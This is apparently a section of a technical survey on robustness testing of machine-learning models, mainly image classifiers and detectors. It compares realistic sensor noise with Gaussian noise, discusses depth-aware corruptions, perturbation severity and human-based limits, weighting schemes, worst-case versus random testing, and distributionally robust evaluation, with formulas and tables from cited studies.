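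These studies mostly concern denoising. Pais, Faccio and colleagues (2026), in *Making the Discrete Continuous*, applied the same physics to a stress test for a model that detects people in images, a task that matters for self-driving cars at night. They took raw pictures of well-lit people and converted each pixel value to the number of electrons the light had released in the sensor. They then simulated darker pictures with the noise the sensor would have produced in less light. For comparison, they made naive versions by dimming every pixel evenly without adjusting the noise.

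To check realism, Pais and colleagues paired each well-lit person with a real person of similar size in a dark scene and darkened the first picture to match the second. The detector's scores on real dark pictures were closer to its scores on the realistic versions than to its scores on the naive ones. On some measures, including the overall score, only the realistic versions were statistically indistinguishable from the real pictures. Scores on both kinds of synthetic picture differed from those on real ones when the predicted box had to overlap the labeled box by at least 80%. Pais and colleagues suggest this may be because the labels on real dark pictures are less precise.

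The synthetic pictures also revealed that the detector did worse in low light. Its overall score fell from 30% at 1,000 electrons per pixel to 10% or less at 10 electrons, and it found nobody below 3.5. On real data, it did about equally well at all light levels, but fewer than 100 of the people in the test set had an average below 100 electrons per pixel, so there was too little data at the lowest levels to confirm the drop. Some of the drop may come from the dark picture and not from the noise, because Pais and colleagues did not brighten the picture in this experiment as a camera would at a higher sensitivity setting.

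### Correlation across space and time

Suppose a detector averages $n$ values, each with noise of standard deviation $\sigma$. If every pair of noise values has correlation $\rho$, the variance of the noise in the average is

$$\operatorname{Var}(\bar\epsilon) = \frac{\sigma^2}{n}\bigl(1 + (n-1)\rho\bigr).$$

If 100 values have independent noise, each with standard deviation $\sigma$, the noise in their average has standard deviation $\sigma/\sqrt{100} = 0.10\sigma$. If every pair of noise terms has correlation 0.1, it is $\sigma\sqrt{10.9/100} = 0.33\sigma$, more than three times as much. Averaging 10,000 values reduces the independent noise to $0.01\sigma$ but the correlated noise only to about $0.32\sigma$. Each value is equally noisy in both cases, so a tester who checks only $\sigma$ would not notice the difference.

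Correlation can also make noise less harmful. An edge detector subtracts neighboring values, and the noise in the difference has standard deviation $\sigma\sqrt{2(1-\rho)}$. This is $1.41\sigma$ for independent noise but $0.45\sigma$ when $\rho = 0.9$. Independent noise can therefore make a test too easy or too hard, depending on how the model combines its inputs.

Most image classifiers receive correlated noise, because a camera mixes neighboring pixels and colors when it turns raw sensor values into an ordinary picture. Plötz and Roth found that this makes denoising harder. The denoiser BM3D scored 37.9 decibels on the finished picture when they applied it before this processing and 34.6 when they applied it afterwards.

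Real sensor noise is also correlated in time and depends on motion, temperature and lighting, according to *The Reality Gap in Robotics* (2025), a review of the differences between simulated and real robots. Many simulators instead use Gaussian noise with a fixed variance. A robot that averages its last 100 distance readings would look steadier in such a simulator than in reality.

More detailed simulators can have the same problem. *DiffPhysCam* (2025) presents a camera simulator that includes hot pixels and the current that builds up in a sensor during a long exposure, but it combines read noise and fixed-pattern noise in a single Gaussian term. A fixed pattern is the same in every frame, so averaging frames does not remove it, whereas noise drawn afresh for each frame would average out. This may not matter much for newer cameras, since Bhatt and Kaiser found that fixed-pattern noise is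 unimportant in modern sensors.

You cannot always tell from a test's name which kind of noise it contains. *VLA Models Are More Generalizable Than You Think* (2025) tests models that control robots from images and instructions. Its "sensor noise" category consists of four kinds of blur and a simulated fog, none of which adds independent noise to each pixel.

Spatial correlation is related to frequency. Any image is a sum of wave patterns, with low frequencies for gradual changes in brightness and high frequencies for fine detail. Independent noise is equally strong at all frequencies, while photographs are strongest at low ones. In *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision*, Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues (2019) used this difference to explain why training on Gaussian noise helps with some corruptions and hurts with others. They trained classifiers with and without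 added noise and tested them on corrupted versions of CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. The table gives the accuracies in percent, averaged over five severities of each corruption.

| Test images | CIFAR-10, standard training | CIFAR-10, noise training | ImageNet, standard training | ImageNet, noise training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 96 | 94 | 76 | 74 |
| Shot noise | 68 | 92 | 43 | 68 |
| Pixelation | 73 | 90 | 58 | 62 |
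| JPEG compression | 80 | 91 | 66 | 70 |
| Fog | 90 | 72 | 57 | 47 |
| Contrast | 82 | 57 | 44 | 36 |

Fog and contrast changes mostly alter low frequencies. Yin and colleagues argue that training on noise teaches a classifier to ignore fine detail and rely more on gradual changes in brightness, which fog disturbs. They tested this by adding noise of equal total strength but different frequencies. When the noise contained only the lowest frequencies, the standard CIFAR-10 classifier made less than half as many errors as the noise-trained one. With high-frequency noise, the noise-trained classifier did far better.

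A stress test that used only Gaussian noise would strongly favor the noise-trained ImageNet classifier, which has 70% accuracy under that noise, compared with 45% for the standard classifier. In fog, however, the noise-trained classifier's accuracy is 10 percentage points lower than the standard one's.

Noise can match the frequencies of a real corruption and still be a poor substitute for it in training. Yin and colleagues trained a classifier on "fog noise", which has the same average strength as simulated fog at every frequency. Its accuracy on the heaviest fog was 46%, compared with 74% for standard training. They suggest that a classifier cannot easily learn to ignore low frequencies, because photographs carry so much of their information there. Fog noise also draws the strength of each wave pattern independently, so it doesn't reproduce how the patterns combine into banks of fog.

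### Heavy tails, bursts and missing values

Gaussian noise almost never produces extreme values. Only about one draw in 1.7 million is more than five standard deviations from zero. If 1% of a sensor's readings have noise ten times as strong as the rest, with the overall standard deviation unchanged, about one reading in 200 is that far from zero. A system that fails on extreme readings could therefore pass a Gaussian test and still fail every few seconds in use.

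The shape of the distribution can matter even if the noise is independent and has the same total strength. Rusak, Schott and colleagues (2020), in *A simple way to make neural networks robust against diverse image corruptions*, measured how much noise it takes to make a ResNet-50 misclassify an image, using the square root of the sum of the noise's squared values. The median was almost the same for Gaussian noise (39.0) and uniform noise (39.1), in which every value within a range is equally likely, but it was only 16.2 for noise from a distribution that they had trained to cause errors.

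The difference between noise types can be larger for networks trained on one of them. Geirhos, Medina Temme and colleagues (2018), in *Generalisation in humans and deep neural networks*, trained networks on images with a single type of distortion and tested them on others. The networks sorted images into 16 everyday classes, so guessing gives about 6% accuracy. Networks trained on uniform noise did better than people on uniform noise but were close to guessing on salt-and-pepper noise, which looks much the same to a person. Networks trained on salt-and-pepper noise showed the reverse pattern. Training on many distortions at once didn't help much. Networks trained on every distortion except one of these two noise types had 11% to 14% accuracy on the missing type, compared with over 70% for a network trained on that type alone.

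Neither of these noise types is Gaussian, and Geirhos and colleagues made the test severe by adding the uniform noise to gray images already reduced to 30% contrast. Rusak and colleagues object that the noise was far stronger than in their own experiments, where training on Gaussian noise did help with other corruptions. When they further trained a pretrained ResNet-50 with Gaussian noise on half of the images, its accuracy on ImageNet-C rose from 39.2% to 49.4%. Excluding the three noise corruptions, which resemble the training noise, accuracy still rose from 42.3% to 47.1%.

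The ImageNet results of Yin and colleagues are less encouraging. Across the nine corruptions they reported other than noise, average accuracy barely changed, from 53.5% to 53.7%, because losses on fog and contrast canceled the gains elsewhere. Differences in training may explain some of the disagreement. Rusak and colleagues kept half of the images clean and tuned the noise level, whereas Yin and colleagues added noise to every image and varied the level at random. Training on Gaussian noise can evidently help with other corruptions, but how much it helps depends on the training procedure and the corruption.

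Independent Gaussian noise does not represent missing values. It is added to the original value, so a system can recover that value by averaging enough readings. When a failed join overwrites recorded activity with zeros, as in the music streaming example, nothing of the original remains. Repeated measurement may not help with a faulty sensor either. A depth camera pointed at a pane of glass can return no reading, however many times the measurement is repeated.

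Failures also tend to come in bursts. Suppose a robot takes 100 readings a second and loses 1% of them. If the losses are independent, any given five readings in a row have a one in ten billion chance of all being missing. If the losses come from a one-second outage every 100 seconds, each outage removes 100 readings in a row. A test that removes readings independently would have the right share of missing data but would almost never include these dangerous outages.

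### Scene geometry and changes of content

Independent noise ignores what the image shows, including how far away things are. Kar, Yeo and colleagues (2022), in *3D Common Corruptions and Data Augmentation*, built a suite of 20 corruptions, most of which use the three-dimensional layout of the scene. Their fog follows the standard optical formula

$$I(p) = R(p)\,t(p) + A\,\bigl(1-t(p)\bigr), \qquad t(p) = e^{-\beta d(p)},$$

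where $R(p)$ is the clean image at pixel $p$, $d(p)$ is the distance to the object there, $A$ is the light scattered by the fog, and $\beta$ sets the thickness. If $\beta$ is 0.05 per meter, 61% of the light from an object 10 meters away reaches the camera, but only 8% from an object 50 meters away. Fog that ignores distance would hide a nearby pedestrian and a distant one equally.

Blur depends on distance too. To simulate an out-of-focus lens, Kar and colleagues divide the scene into layers by depth, blur each layer according to its distance from the region in focus, and recombine the layers. For motion blur, they compute the camera's view at several points along its path and combine the views, so nearby objects blur more than distant ones.

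The focus effects were checked against 200 images made with Adobe After Effects, a commercial visual-effects program. When a model estimated surface orientation in both versions, its errors had a correlation of 0.80. The correlation was weaker for ordinary blur, which ignores depth. This supports the method, but After Effects images are also synthetic, so the comparison does not show how well either version matches a real lens.

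Most photographs come without depth measurements, so Kar and colleagues also tried depths estimated by another model. The resulting errors correlated with those from true depths at 0.90 for near focus, 0.78 for fog and 0.69 for far focus. Estimated depths let them apply some of the corruptions to ImageNet. Results for robust classifiers generally followed a similar pattern to those on ImageNet-C, with some exceptions. For example, a classifier that Rusak and colleagues had trained on their error-causing noise did better than AugMix on ImageNet-C, but only about as well as AugMix on the more realistic depth-aware version.

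Adding noise also doesn't change what is in the scene. It can't put a plant in front of a refrigerator, turn a summer street into a winter one or introduce a kind of vehicle absent from the training data. Kar and colleagues simulate blocked objects by moving a virtual camera until one object hides part of another. For one model that outlines objects, performance on a refrigerator stayed about the same until half of it was hidden, while performance on a couch fell steadily from the start. Increasing $\sigma$ would not have shown this difference, because noise affects the whole image and hides no particular object.

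### Gaussian noise as a controlled probe

Despite these omissions, Gaussian noise is useful for measuring how sensitive a model is to a simple, well-defined disturbance. Anyone can reproduce the test exactly, without knowing anything about the camera. A realistic noise model needs calibration for each device and can be wrong in ways that are hard to detect, as with the iPhone. Accuracy under Gaussian noise is also geometrically related to the distance from an input to the nearest error, which makes it relevant to worst-case testing.

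*Unlocking Noise-Resistant Vision* (2025) uses Gaussian noise in this way. It ranks 1,174 trained image classifiers by accuracy on ImageNet, adds Gaussian noise and ranks them again. A classifier that moves from 50th to 20th place counts as relatively robust. Classifiers with large kernels, which combine pixels over larger patches, consistently moved up, as did those that work at low resolution. Because so many models are tested with the same noise, the comparison can point to design choices that would be hard to spot if several things changed at once.

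Even a probe's results can depend on whether the noise is independent. A larger patch averages more pixels, which removes a lot of independent noise but much less correlated noise. The advantage of large kernels might therefore shrink if neighboring pixels had similar noise. A tester could check this by repeating the comparison with the same $\sigma$ and a correlation of, say, 0.1 between nearby pixels. Any change in the ranking would then be due to the correlation, since nothing else would have changed.

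## How strong should a perturbation be?

A perturbation can be too weak to reveal anything, or so strong that the correct answer is lost. *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?* (2026) includes an extreme example of the first problem. One of its six perturbations rotates each image by 2°, but this left every image in OCTMNIST, a set of small retinal scans, unchanged. In an image 28 pixels across, the usual size for this dataset, a 2° rotation moves each pixel less than half a pixel horizontally and vertically, so rounding puts it back where it started.

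Perturbations that alter the image may still have little effect on the model. In *VLM-RobustBench*, Saxena, Suglia and Minervini (2026) tested nine vision-language models with 42 types of alteration at three severities. On one set of questions about pictures, 64% to 91% of the low-severity alterations, depending on the model, lowered accuracy by at most one percentage point.

*SwordBench* (2026) leaves out the highest severity of ImageNet-C because the corruption often hides the object. Text has the same problem, since one typing error rarely matters but enough of them make a sentence unreadable.

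Very strong perturbations also make it hard to compare models. *AegisBench* (Vinaykumar and Kamasani, 2026) simulated disaster conditions in drone images to test three systems that search for missing people. When the light was cut to about 4.5% of its original level, all three systems found nobody, so the test could not rank them. The result was still a useful warning, since only 2 of 759 people were detected in 300 real drone images taken at night.

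### Fixed levels chosen by eye

Most corruption suites have a few numbered severities, with settings that the designers picked so that each level looks worse than the last. Fixed levels are easy to reproduce, but the same number can mean very different things for different corruptions. Becker, Weiss and colleagues (2026), in *A Causally Grounded Taxonomy for Image Degradation Robustness Evaluation*, measured this by applying ImageNet-C-style corruptions to ordinary photographs and comparing the results with the originals. One of their measures was the peak signal-to-noise ratio. For pixel values between 0 and 1, it is

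$$\text{PSNR} = 10\log_{10}\frac{1}{\text{MSE}},$$

where MSE is the mean squared difference between the two images. A lower value means a larger change. The table gives some of their results in decibels.

| Corruption | Severity 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | 22.3 | 19.0 | 15.8 | 13.1 | 10.6 |
| JPEG compression | 28.1 | 27.2 | 26.7 | 25.5 | 24.4 |
| Frost | 12.4 | 10.6 | 9.7 | 10.3 | 9.8 |
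| Elastic stretching | 14.4 | 12.8 | 18.7 | 18.6 | 18.2 |

By this measure, the strongest JPEG compression changes an image less than the weakest Gaussian noise. Frost hardly gets stronger after severity 2, and elastic stretching is milder at severity 5 than at severity 1.

Vinaykumar and Kamasani tried to make their levels more meaningful by tying almost every corruption to a measured quantity, such as the image's average brightness or contrast. They checked on 20 images that the quantity's average moved steadily in the right direction with severity. This puts the levels of each corruption in order, but it doesn't make different corruptions equally hard. At the highest severity, their simulated smoke and dust left almost the same contrast (0.0475 and 0.0489), yet one detector found 39% of the people through the smoke and only 6% through the dust.

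Image size matters too. Vinaykumar and Kamasani scaled their motion blur to image width, so the strongest blur was 100 pixels long in one dataset and 16 in the other. Most people in both datasets were about the same size in pixels, so the same severity level blurred them much more in the first dataset.

It might seem simpler to give every perturbation the same pixel distance,

$$\|x'-x\|_2=\sqrt{\sum_i (x'_i-x_i)^2}.$$

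However, the $L_2$ distance ignores where the changes are. In a grayscale image of 100 × 100 pixels, brightening every pixel by 0.05 gives a distance of $\sqrt{10{,}000 \times 0.05^2} = 5$. Turning a black square of 5 × 5 pixels white also gives $\sqrt{25 \times 1^2} = 5$. Most viewers would barely notice the first change, but the second could erase a decimal point or a distant pedestrian.

Models are also more sensitive to some kinds of perturbation than to others. In tests by Saxena and colleagues, a strong reduction in brightness lowered accuracy by 1.6 points on average, whereas a mild frosted-glass blur, which shuffles nearby pixels, lowered it by 8.1. The researchers suspect that shuffling is especially harmful to models that process images in small patches. The mild blur also did more damage than the two stronger versions, so testing only the strongest level would have underestimated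 the problem.

### Limits based on human performance

Another approach is to use people to decide how much change a model should tolerate. Hu, Salay and colleagues (2022), in *If a Human Can See It, So Should Your System*, propose that changes that do not affect people's decisions should not affect a vision system's decisions either. To put different alterations on one scale, they use visual information fidelity (VIF), an estimate of how much of the information in the original image a viewer can still extract from the altered one. They define the visual change as

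$$\Delta_v = 1-\text{VIF},$$

and set it to 0 if the alteration is invisible or improves the image. The result depends on the image as well as the setting. Brightening a dark photograph may make an object easier to see, but the same setting can wash out a photograph that is already bright.

Hu and colleagues then measured where human performance starts to fall. They showed about 2,000 people images for a fifth of a second each and asked whether each one contained a car. For each of eight alterations, they used 1,000 altered images, and five people judged each image. They grouped the images by $\Delta_v$, smoothed the results, and used a statistical test to find the point where accuracy dropped significantly below accuracy on the originals.

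For ImageNet photographs, this limit was 0.98 for defocus blur, 0.91 for Gaussian noise, 0.84 for frost and 0.48 for random color changes. For the much smaller images of CIFAR-10, the limit for frost was 0.61. A tester therefore can't apply one dataset's limit to another.

The fixed levels of ImageNet-C stopped short of what people could tolerate for Gaussian noise, defocus blur and frost, but exceeded it for brightness. A different range can also change which model looks best. One network came first of seven on the JPEG images of CIFAR-10-C, the small-image version of the benchmark. When Hu and colleagues sampled from the full range that people tolerated, its accuracy was 94.4%, compared with 97.0% for the best network. The benchmark's top three networks were within 0.2 points of each other, though, so their order was never very secure.

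Shen, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing Visually-Continuous Corruption Robustness of Neural Networks Relative to Human Performance*, extended the method to the whole range from no visible change to complete loss of visual information. Their score is the average accuracy over that range:

$$R_a=\int_0^1 a(v)\,dv,$$

where $a(v)$ is the accuracy on images with visual change $v$. They estimated this curve for 21 networks, and for people with the help of 7,718 participants, who sorted images with 14 corruptions into 16 classes.

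Testing at fixed levels, as ImageNet-C does, can leave much of the range of visual change ($\Delta_v$) untested. One study divided this range into 40 equal parts and counted a part as covered if it contained at least 20 test images. ImageNet-C covered between 33% of the range (for motion blur and glass blur) and 59% (for brightness), while the study's own test sets covered between 59% and 100%. For Gaussian noise, ImageNet-C had almost no images with a visual change below 0.5, so mild noise barely counted towards its scores. This affected some comparisons. For example, of two networks trained on images with altered textures, the one that did better on ImageNet-C's Gaussian noise did worse over the full range.

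An image that people can no longer recognize may still contain enough information to classify it. Under Gaussian noise, the three best networks were more accurate than people once $\Delta_v$ exceeded 0.85, and people might have done better with more than a fifth of a second to look. $\Delta_v$ also does not suit geometric changes such as rotation, and perturbations with the same $\Delta_v$ can differ in difficulty for models. People did about equally well with four types of noise, but at high levels the networks did better with uniform noise than with Gaussian noise.

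### Checking that the correct answer survives

The most direct way to check that the original label is still correct and recoverable is to show the altered inputs to people who have not been told the label. *Benchmarking Generative AI Models for Deep Learning Test Input Generation* (2024) showed each image that had fooled a classifier to two people, with 364 participants in total. It used people rather than automatic validators because the validators check whether an image resembles the training data and can miss a change of label.

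An image can look realistic and still have the wrong label. *When and Why Test Generators for Deep Learning Produce Invalid Inputs* (2022) compared tools that create new test images. For photographs of house numbers, on average only 38% of the images that people accepted as valid still showed the original digit. The tool with the second-highest share of valid images kept the original label in only 9% of them. These tools can change the shape of a digit, so mild noise or blur should cause this problem less often.

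Testers often check simpler perturbations less thoroughly. *PerturbationDrive* (2026), which presents a tool for testing driver-assistance systems, inspected each type of perturbation by hand and kept those that preserved the meaning of the scene. Checking by type takes little work, but a fog that is harmless in most images may completely hide a distant pedestrian in another.

Checking a sample of altered images helps estimate how often a perturbation changes an image's true class. *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?* reports that all 420 images screened kept their original class. If those images were a random sample and the judgments were reliable, the true share of changed labels would be below about 0.7% with 95% confidence. This result applies only to the mild perturbations in that study, so a tester who raises the severity has to check again.

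Some labels record an object's position as well as its class. Becker and colleagues warn that elastic stretching moves objects without moving their labeled boxes, so a detector can lose points for finding an object in its new position. Vinaykumar and Kamasani avoided this by limiting the ripple in their simulated floodwater to about 1.4 pixels, far less than the size of a person.

Several mild perturbations can together hide the answer, so combinations are harder to check than single perturbations. Four perturbations at six levels each, counting "none" as a level, give 1,296 combinations. *TESTNAV* (2026) searches for combinations that greatly reduce the model's performance but degrade the input only a little, and leaves the most promising ones for a person to inspect.

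### Ranges and frequencies from operating conditions

A third way to set severity is to start from the conditions in which the system will operate, which engineers call its operational design domain. The system may never have to work in the thickest fog in which people can still recognize an object. *Deep Learning Safety Concerns in Automated Driving Perception* (2023) quotes the definition from an industry standard for automated driving. The definition includes limits on environment, geography and time of day, as well as features of the road and traffic.

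The tester has to translate such a verbal description into settings. Suppose a vehicle may drive itself only if visibility is at least 100 meters, where visibility means the distance at which 2% of an object's contrast remains. In the fog formula from the previous section, the share of light that gets through is $e^{-\beta d}$. Setting $e^{-100\beta}=0.02$ gives $\beta = 0.039$ per meter, so the test should cover values from 0 to 0.039. The fog with $\beta = 0.05$ in the earlier example would be outside the domain.

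Other limits come from the equipment or from people who know it. *TestifAI* (2026) suggests using a camera's focal range to limit how far a test zooms in. *Search-based Robustness Testing of Laptop Refurbishing Robotic Software* (2026) bases its limits on domain knowledge and discussions with industrial partners.

A range alone doesn't show how often each condition occurs. For fog, the tester could use visibility records from the places and hours in which the vehicle will drive. The frequencies must match the conditions in which the system operates, which may be quite different from typical weather. For example, Vinaykumar and Kamasani point out that search drones fly because something has gone wrong, often in a flood, in a storm or at night.

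Conditions also occur together. If fog is most common before dawn, sampling fog and darkness independently will produce too few images with both. *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data* (2026) proposes deriving the domain from recorded data, which can capture such links. But the records may contain few examples of rare conditions, which makes them least reliable for the conditions that are most likely to cause failures.

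A more basic difficulty, which *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026) notes, is that engineers often use machine learning because they can't fully specify the operating conditions. They can set limits on weather or speed, but not on everything that might appear in an image.

### How to weight the severities

A model's overall score is $\sum_s w_s A_s$, where $A_s$ is its accuracy at severity $s$ and $w_s$ is the weight of that severity, with the weights adding up to 1. The choice of weights can determine which model scores highest, as in this invented example.

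| | Severity 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Equal weights | Field frequencies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A accuracy (%) | 90 | 88 | 80 | 60 | 30 | 69.6 | 86.7 |
| Model B accuracy (%) | 86 | 85 | 82 | 72 | 55 | 76.0 | 84.5 |
| Share of inputs in use (%) | 60 | 25 | 10 | 4 | 1 | | |

When all severities are weighted equally, B leads by 6.4 points. When they are weighted by their frequency in the field, A leads by 2.2 points, because 85% of the inputs are at the two mildest severities, where A is better. Testing only severity 3 would put B ahead by 2 points.

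Field frequencies are the right weights for estimating accuracy in use. *Assessing the Reliability of Deep Learning Classifiers Through Robustness Evaluation* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2021) applies the same idea to the whole input space. It divides the space into small cells, estimates how likely the model is to make a mistake in each, and weights each estimate by how often the system will receive inputs from that cell. The weighted sum is the probability of a mistake per input.

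Equal weights are reasonable if the severities are about equally common, or as a simple summary when nobody knows how common they are. In the second case, the accuracy at each severity should accompany the average, so that readers can apply their own weights.

Neither weighting is enough when some mistakes do much more harm than others. The tester should then compare expected harm,

$$H=\sum_s f_s\,h_s\,(1-A_s),$$

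where $f_s$ is the frequency of severity $s$ and $h_s$ is the harm from one mistake there. Out of 10,000 inputs, model A makes 1,100 mistakes at severities 1 to 3 and 230 at severities 4 and 5. Model B makes 1,395 and 157. If every mistake is equally harmful, A is better. If a mistake at severity 4 or 5 does ten times as much harm as one at a milder severity, the totals are 3,400 for A and 2,965 for B, so B is better. More than half of each model's harm then comes from just 5% of the inputs. The two models change places when a mistake in severe conditions is about four times as harmful.

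The frequencies are usually uncertain, so it is worth checking how wrong they would have to be to change the decision. If severity 5 made up about 9% of inputs instead of 1%, and severity 1 were rarer by the same amount, A would no longer be more accurate.

The tester can measure accuracy at each severity separately and apply the field frequencies as weights afterwards, so the test set does not need to match those frequencies. If 1,000 inputs were drawn at those frequencies, only about ten would be at severity 5, and the standard error of A's accuracy there would be about 14 percentage points. With 200 inputs at each severity, it would be about 3 points.

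## Should perturbations be drawn at random or searched for the worst case?

A corruption suite usually draws perturbations at random and averages the results. A tester can instead search for the perturbation that harms performance most. The average and worst-case scores can be far apart, even for the same model and set of perturbations.

Let $\ell$ be the loss, a number for how bad a prediction is, such as 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. For a model $f$ and a perturbation rule $T$ with severity $s$ and randomness $z$, the average loss and the worst-case loss are

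$$L_{\text{avg}}=\mathbb E_{(x,y)}\,\mathbb E_{s,z}\bigl[\ell(f(T(x,s,z)),y)\bigr],\qquad L_{\text{worst}}=\mathbb E_{(x,y)}\Bigl[\max_{(s,z)\in\mathcal A}\ell(f(T(x,s,z)),y)\Bigr],$$

where $\mathcal A$ is the set of permitted settings. Suppose a perturbation moves an image by up to three pixels sideways and up to three vertically, which gives 49 positions including the original one. If the model misclassifies every image at exactly one of these positions, its accuracy is 98% for random positions and 0% for the worst ones.

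The average is the better estimate of accuracy in deployment if the settings occur about as often there as in the test. A good worst-case score is reassuring even when nobody knows how common each condition is, because the average loss cannot exceed $L_{\text{worst}}$ however the settings are distributed within $\mathcal A$. The worst-case score is also the relevant one if an attacker will choose the perturbation. But the measured score is a guaranteed bound only if the search finds the true maximum, and a search that finds no errors may have been too weak.

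Some tests combine random sampling with a search for the worst case. *Benchmarking Sensor-Fault Robustness in Forecasting* (2026) averages over severity within each of eight fault scenarios, then scores each model on the scenario that degrades its performance most. Rusak and colleagues train a noise distribution to cause errors, then draw from it at random for each test. Testers of language-model agents have similarly optimized a noise generator against a reference agent.

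### How far away is the nearest error?

A model's error rate under random noise can indicate how small a perturbation could cause an error in the worst case. *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* explains the connection geometrically, treating an image as a point in a space with one dimension for each number in the image. If the model's errors fill a half-space, they occupy everything beyond a flat boundary at distance $d$ from the image.

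Only the part of the noise that points straight at the boundary matters. For independent Gaussian noise, this part has standard deviation $\sigma$, however many pixels the image has. The noise therefore crosses the boundary with probability $\mu=\Phi(-d/\sigma)$, where $\Phi(t)$ is the probability that a standard bell curve gives a value below $t$. Solving for the distance gives

$$d=-\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(\mu).$$

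A model can be 99% accurate under visible noise and still fail after an invisible change. If noise with $\sigma=0.1$ causes errors in 1% of noisy copies, then $\Phi^{-1}(0.01)=-2.33$ and the boundary is 0.23 away. A typical noise vector has length about $\sigma\sqrt n$ for an image with $n$ values. A color image of 224 × 224 pixels has 150,528 values, so this length is about 39, roughly 170 times the distance to the boundary. A change of length 0.23 spread evenly over the image alters each value by 0.0006, less than a sixth of one step on the usual 256-level scale.

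Converting an error rate into a distance to the nearest error relies on the flat-boundary assumption. Without it, a 1% error rate is compatible with very different distances. In this many dimensions, nearly all noise vectors have almost the same length (38.8, with a standard deviation of 0.07). If every point more than 38.96 from the image were an error, noise would still cause 1% errors, but the nearest error would be about 39 away instead of 0.23. Conversely, a thin spike of errors could reach almost to the image without random noise ever hitting it.

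A related result holds for error regions of any shape. If noise causes errors with probability $\mu$, below one half, then at least half of the noisy images are within $-\sigma\Phi^{-1}(\mu)$ of an error. This follows from the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality, which gives a lower bound on how much of a Gaussian distribution lies near a region of given probability. Whether the clean image is also that close to an error depends on the shape of the region's boundary.

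Experiments suggest that the boundary is often close to flat in this respect. For each test image, the researchers found the noise level that produced a 1% error rate, then used a gradient-based search to look for the nearest error. For most CIFAR-10 and ImageNet images, the distance to that error was close to the prediction. On a photograph of a panda, for example, the formula predicted a misclassification as one particular class at distance 0.246, and the search found one at 0.189. The worst fit was for a network trained on worst-case perturbations (adversarial training), whose errors were farther away than predicted. An adversarially trained network for handwritten digits did not follow the relation at all. It resisted small worst-case perturbations better than an ordinary network but was no better under noise.

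Robustness to random noise and robustness to worst-case perturbations are usually linked, so random noise can help check worst-case claims. Several published defenses seemed to resist attack only because they disrupted the gradients that guide the search. None of them improved accuracy under Gaussian noise, so a simple noise test would have raised doubts. Good results under small worst-case perturbations don't guarantee robustness to other changes. Adversarial training lowered accuracy under the strongest contrast change from 85% to 55%.

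### Worst-case distributions

So far, the search has altered each input separately. A tester can also search over whole test distributions. If $P$ is the distribution of the existing data and $D$ measures how far another distribution $Q$ is from it, the worst-case loss within distance $\rho$ is

$$\sup_{Q:\,D(Q,P)\le\rho}\ \mathbb E_{(x,y)\sim Q}\bigl[\ell(f(x),y)\bigr],$$

where the supremum is the smallest upper bound on the loss. Researchers call this distributionally robust evaluation. The limit $\rho$ applies to the distribution as a whole, so the search may leave most cases alone and change a few of them a lot.

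The choice of $D$ determines what kind of shift the search can find. An *f*-divergence compares the probabilities that two distributions give to the same cases:

$$D_\phi(Q\,\|\,P)=\mathbb E_P\!\left[\phi\!\left(\frac{dQ}{dP}\right)\right],$$

where $\phi$ is a convex function with $\phi(1)=0$. With common choices such as the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a finite distance requires $Q$ to use only cases that already occur under $P$. When $P$ is a dataset, the search can give observed cases more or less weight but cannot create new ones. The Wasserstein distance instead measures how far the cases have to move to turn one distribution into the other. In its squared form,

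$$W_2^2(Q,P)=\min_{\pi}\ \mathbb E_{(x',x)\sim\pi}\,\|x'-x\|^2,$$

where $\pi$ ranges over all ways of matching cases in $Q$ with cases in $P$.

Blanchet, Cui and colleagues (2024), in *Stability Evaluation via Distributional Perturbation Analysis*, used a toy dataset to compare reweighting data points with moving them. It had two features and 200 points, half from a bell-shaped cloud around (2, 2) and half from one around (−1, −1), and a simple linear classifier separated the two groups. They searched for the smallest change that would raise the average loss from 0.1 to 0.5. With reweighting alone, a few points near the boundary received most of the weight. With movement alone, many points moved a long way. Allowing both gave moderate movements and spread the weight more evenly.

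In a second version, they counted errors and raised the error rate from 1% to 30%. If 1% means two of the 200 points, reweighting has to give those two points 30% of the total weight, 30 times their original share. Moving the points instead requires pushing another 58 across the boundary, starting with the closest. A classifier with no errors on the dataset would therefore pass any reweighting test, however large the permitted shift, although moving the points slightly might cause errors.

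Moving the points also has a weakness, because they keep their original labels. If a point moved from the center of one cloud to the center of the other, its label would be wrong in most cases, since the other class is about 8,000 times more likely there, and a classifier would be right to predict that other class.

Blanchet and colleagues instead fix the unacceptable loss and find the smallest shift that causes it. *A Survey on Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2024) describes such measures as easier to interpret because the tester does not have to choose $\rho$ in advance. A hospital may know the lowest accuracy it can accept but not how far its patient data will be from the training data in Wasserstein distance.

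The type of distance can also change which model looks best. Blanchet and colleagues compared adversarial training with a method that gives extra weight to high-loss examples, using data on income, health insurance and COVID-19 deaths. Adversarially trained models were more stable when the test mainly moved cases, and the other models when it mainly reweighted them. The tester should therefore match the distance to the expected shift, as in the music streaming example.

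### A controlled shift in one feature

Monteiro and Loubes (2026), in *Evaluating Black-Box Vulnerabilities with Wasserstein-Constrained Data Perturbations*, use the Wasserstein distance to shift one property of a dataset by a chosen amount. They find

$$\min_Q W_2^2(Q,P)\quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathbb E_Q[\Phi(x)]=t,$$

where $\Phi$ is the property, such as age, and $t$ is its new average. Each case $x$ moves to the point $x'$ that minimizes $\|x'-x\|^2-\lambda\Phi(x')$, and the tester sets $\lambda$ so that the average comes out at $t$. When $\Phi$ is a single feature, the solution adds $\lambda/2$ to that feature in every case. To raise the average age from 40 to 45, the method makes everyone five years older.

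This method finds the closest dataset with a given average, not the one with the highest loss, so it is not a worst-case search. It provides no correct labels for the altered cases, so instead of accuracy, Monteiro and Loubes report how many predictions change. They vary each feature's average in 21 steps, from the feature's 5th percentile to its 95th.

The tabular test used the Adult Income dataset, which has 48,842 records, and models that predict whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. Shifting age changed nearly 10% of the predictions, as did shifting years of education. These changes may be correct, because income varies with age and education.

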